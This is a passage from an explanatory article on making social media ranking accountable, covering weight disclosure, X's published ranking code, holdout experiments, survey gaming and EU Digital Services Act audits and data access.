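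A platform could manipulate even this disclosure by changing its units. Suppose a ranking gives a post 6 points for each minute of predicted viewing time. If the company measures time in seconds instead, the weight becomes 0.1, which looks sixty times smaller although every post keeps the same score. "Better Feeds" recommends multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the quantity it applies to. If predicted viewing time has a standard deviation of half a minute, the result is 6 × 0.5 = 3 in minutes and 0.1 × 30 = 3 in seconds.

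Disclosing only which quartile each weight falls in would hide large changes. If a score has twelve weights, the top quartile contains three, and the platform could double the largest without moving any weight into a different quartile. Moehring and colleagues also ask for the overall distribution of the weights, which would show that one of the three had grown but not necessarily which one.

Platforms whose neural networks predict a post's total value directly have no such list to report, so they would explain how they assigned values to past behaviour in training.

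### Why weights alone say little

People can easily misread exact figures, as many did with the weights that X published in August 2026. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a report had a weight of −234, so many readers concluded that one report cancelled 468 likes. X added a correction the next day, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not the number of likes and reports a post has received, and a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like.

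Suppose the predicted chance of a like has a standard deviation of 0.03 across posts, and the predicted chance of a report has a standard deviation of 0.00003. "Better Feeds" proposes multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its prediction, which gives 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015 for likes and 234 × 0.00003 = 0.007 for reports. Likes would therefore affect the order of the feed about twice as much as reports, despite having a far smaller weight.

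Even if outsiders know an adjusted weight, they can't tell from it which posts benefit. Suppose replies have a weight of 5, and the model predicts a 2% chance of a reply to a gardening post and a 10% chance of a reply to a political one. Raising the weight to 10 adds 0.1 to the gardening post's score and 0.5 to the political post's. The change would push political posts up the feed, even though the formula has no term for politics.

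Outsiders could foresee how a platform will rank content only if they had the model's predictions. In his article for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan explains that platforms generally can't release their trained models without violating users' privacy. He adds that the training data matters much more than the code, since two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

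### The code X has published

X is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, which it did in stages during 2026.

| Release | What X added | What outsiders still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Code for the "For You" feed | The weights, the training data and the trained model |
| 15 May | A version that outsiders could run, with a small trained model | The weights and the full-size model |
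| 13 August | The weights, the filtering rules and the code that trains the full-size model | Real user data, and proof that X runs this code |

X said it had left the weights out of the January release "for security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that such releases create a pretence of transparency, because people may think they can use the code for an audit when they can't. The August release partly addressed this complaint and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot. It included synthetic data for experiments, which engineers can use to see how the system works but not what the model has learned from X's users.

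The code does allow one check on X's objective. X's May documentation and Antipov's list from the August code include only predictions of what people will do on the platform, such as replying, sharing or pressing "not interested", and none of how they would answer a survey. If X claimed to rank posts by what users say is worth their time, this formula would be good evidence against the claim.

X's published code is fairly current, though new versions have come late. In January Elon Musk promised one every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), but the major releases that followed came after gaps of about sixteen and thirteen weeks. The unofficial reading of the code from December found newer weights than those of August, so X has apparently kept updating them.

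Publishing code doesn't prove that a company uses it. Musk said in July that he would publish all of X's code after a security review and invite outsiders to verify that the live system matched it (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). They would need access to X's servers to do so. Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

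Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that Keith Coleman, a vice president at X, said the company wanted people to audit and criticise the code, and promised to listen. This is still not accountability by Bovens's definition, because the release gives nobody the power to make X answer when a critic asks, for example, why copying a link counts for as much as 40 likes.

### What earns a team its bonus

A ranking formula shows what a platform optimises today, but the metrics used to judge its engineers' performance are a better guide to what it will optimise next. Many technology companies give each team an objective and a few numerical targets, and may tie pay to meeting them. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish these targets. They don't ask for every number a company tracks, because there may be thousands, and outsiders wouldn't know which take priority when two conflict.

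If a team's only targets were daily users and time spent, outsiders would have reason to doubt the company's claim to serve users' values, whatever its ranking formula included. Disclosing team targets might also have revealed TikTok's requirement that its screen-time tools reduce usage by no more than 5%.

A company could publish one set of targets and reward its staff for meeting another. Moehring and colleagues therefore want an independent auditor to check the published targets, which would probably mean reading performance reviews and bonus records. They would also let regulators grant exceptions, since publishing a target can reveal an unlaunched product.

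### Two weeks against a year

None of these disclosures would show whether a feed is good for its users. To find out, Moehring and colleagues want each platform to start a holdout experiment every year, lasting at least twelve months. The holdout group would get no updates except those meant to prevent immediate harm, such as changes that reduce suicidal thoughts. The platform would publish how many people in each group were still active after one, six and twelve months, along with their survey answers.

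Suppose a company runs a two-week test of promoting posts that provoke arguments. People in the test spend 63 minutes a day on the app instead of 60 and are just as satisfied as before, so the company makes the change for everyone except a holdout group.

| | Holdout group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day after two weeks | 60 | 63 |
| Satisfied after two weeks | 70% | 70% |
| Still using the app after a year | 90% | 80% |
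| Minutes a day after a year, counting people who left as zero | 54 | 50.4 |
| Satisfied after a year, among those who stayed | 66% | 60% |

The change raised use by 5% in the test, but after a year it had lowered use by about 7% and satisfaction by six points. Without a holdout group, the company would know only that satisfaction had fallen from 70% to 60%, and might blame a grim election year. Satisfaction in the holdout group, which went through the same year without the change, fell by four points, so the change caused the other six. That six-point gap understates the damage because it excludes the unhappiest people, who had left. If everyone who left counts as dissatisfied, the gap grows to about eleven points.

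Companies have occasionally published results from tests that withheld a feature from some users. Meta has reported on a group who saw no advertisements for years, and Twitter on a group without personalised feeds.

The yearly holdout in "Better Feeds" compares this year's product with last year's, but both may have the same objective, a weakness the paper doesn't discuss. If both versions keep users up until one in the morning, the experiment will find no difference and the company can report that its changes did no harm. Testing the objective would require a group of users whose feed ranks posts by something else. The yearly holdout also measures the combined effect of all the changes a platform makes in a year, so the benefits of one change can hide the harm from another.

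A company can also cheat by neglecting the holdout group. If it stops retraining the models behind the old feed, that feed's recommendations will go stale and the new feed will look better than it is. Moehring and colleagues want an auditor to inspect the ranking each group gets and to check that the holdout group resembles the platform's users as a whole.

Long holdouts are rare, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute warns that they are a particular burden for small platforms. Moehring and colleagues want a holdout group large enough to detect a change of one percentage point. If about 70% of users are satisfied, the same rule of thumb as before gives around 33,600 survey answers from each group. If one person in five answers, the holdout group needs 168,000 people, which is a tiny fraction of a billion users but 84% of a platform with 200,000. The small platform could settle for detecting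 a change of five points, which would take a group of about 6,700. But those people would miss a year of new features, and the company would have fewer users for other tests.

### When the measure becomes the target

A company that has to publish a satisfaction score has a reason to raise it in whatever way is easiest. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistic tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

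The timing of a survey can change its result. Suppose half of all visits to an app happen during the day, when 80% of people are satisfied, and half happen late at night, when 40% are. A survey that sampled visits evenly would find 60% satisfaction. If the company asks nine tenths of its questions during the day, it will find 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%, even though no one's feed has improved. It could get a similar result by asking people just after they have seen a friend's wedding photos.

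A platform can also influence survey results through its choice of wording. A user might say yes both when asked whether she enjoyed her visit and when asked whether she wishes she had stopped sooner. The platform could truthfully publish only the first answer. Former employees have said that Facebook chose the wording of its "good for the world" survey because the answers suited its existing measures.

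Survey results can also be inflated without anyone planning it. If a ranking system learns from survey answers, and surveys tend to appear after the tenth post, it may learn to put something heartwarming tenth. Platforms can prevent this by showing surveys at random moments.

Creators adapt as well. Two weeks after X's August release, Houghton (2026) advised musicians in *X Opens Algorithm* on how video, reply exchanges and link penalties would affect their promotion on the platform. People even adapt to guesses about the algorithm. After the January release, which contained no weights, a post advising that X "will reward people who conversate" got more than 350,000 views. Thickstun told Engadget that nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had released.

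Creators would try to influence a human-centred objective too. If a video site ranked by predicted answers to "Was this worth your time?", creators would soon end their videos by reminding viewers to say yes. Surveys have one advantage over buttons, because the platform chooses whom to ask and a creator can't send fans to fill them in. X protects its buttons differently. According to Antipov, a report affects the ranking only if the post appeared in the home feed of the person reporting it, so a group that shares a link and reports the post together should have little effect.

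Narayanan acknowledges that publishing a formula may help people game it, but argues that this is no reason for secrecy, because platforms can detect gaming and make their rankings more resistant to it. This takes staff, and he noted that Twitter had just let many of its engineers go.

### Surveys the platform doesn't run

A platform's score is harder to manipulate if someone outside the company collects it. Regulators in Britain and Australia already regularly survey people about their experiences online, and Moehring and colleagues suggest using surveys like these to check platforms' own figures. A regulator doesn't need any data from the company to do this, and it can choose the wording, ask about several platforms at once, and include people who have left. If a platform's own satisfaction score rises for three years while the regulator finds growing regret among users, the platform should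 explain the difference.

Outside surveys also matter because companies don't always publish the results of their own. Meta surveyed minors about experiences such as unwanted sexual advances, but the findings became public only through a lawsuit.

These surveys are too imprecise to detect small changes. If a regulator interviews 5,000 people and a fifth of them use a particular platform, it has 1,000 answers about that platform and could easily miss a year-to-year change of less than about four percentage points.

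Surveys can't isolate the effect of ranking. In a 2024 Harris Poll that Moehring and colleagues cite, almost half of Generation Z respondents regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, while far fewer regretted that of YouTube or Netflix. YouTube and Netflix also personalise their rankings, so the regret may have more to do with short videos, arguments with strangers or pressure from friends.

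### Audits and access to data

Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the Act. The Act doesn't tell platforms what to optimise, so a platform that ranks purely by engagement could pass if it describes its ranking accurately and deals with the risks. The audit can catch a false description of an objective, but it isn't designed to judge whether the objective is good. "Better Feeds" proposes audits that would reveal more, because the auditor would compare the published targets with the real ones and inspect both groups in a holdout experiment.

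Article 40 comes closer to Bovens's definition. It lets regulators demand data from very large platforms and require them to explain the design, logic and testing of their ranking systems. A regulator could use it to ask which metric decided a particular A/B test. Platforms that refuse or mislead regulators risk a fine.

The article also lets approved researchers request internal data, but only to study "systemic risks" and how platforms deal with them. A researcher who wanted to know whether a feed matched its users' values would have to present the mismatch as a risk to, for example, mental well-being. If a request would expose trade secrets, the platform can ask for it to be changed. Researchers have been able to apply only since October 2025, so there has been little time for a study that needs a year of data.

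Platforms must also let researchers use data that is already public, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this. Platforms have been reducing the access they offer voluntarily. Meta has closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to follow public posts. X has raised the price of its data, and Reddit has tightened its terms.

Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms continuously publish samples of the posts that reach the most people, the posts that get the most engagement, and the posts a typical user sees in one session. Meta already publishes a quarterly report on Facebook's most-viewed content, but it covers only the top 20 posts, links, pages and websites. A sample of typical sessions would be more useful because it would show how much of a feed comes from accounts people follow and how much from strangers. Such a sample would probably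 miss harms that affect few people.

Public samples also don't show what users think of the posts in their feeds. The 2023 audit of Twitter asked people to rate the tweets in their own feeds. A regulator could repeat that kind of study every year with a paid, representative panel, and the platform would not know whose feeds the regulator was checking.
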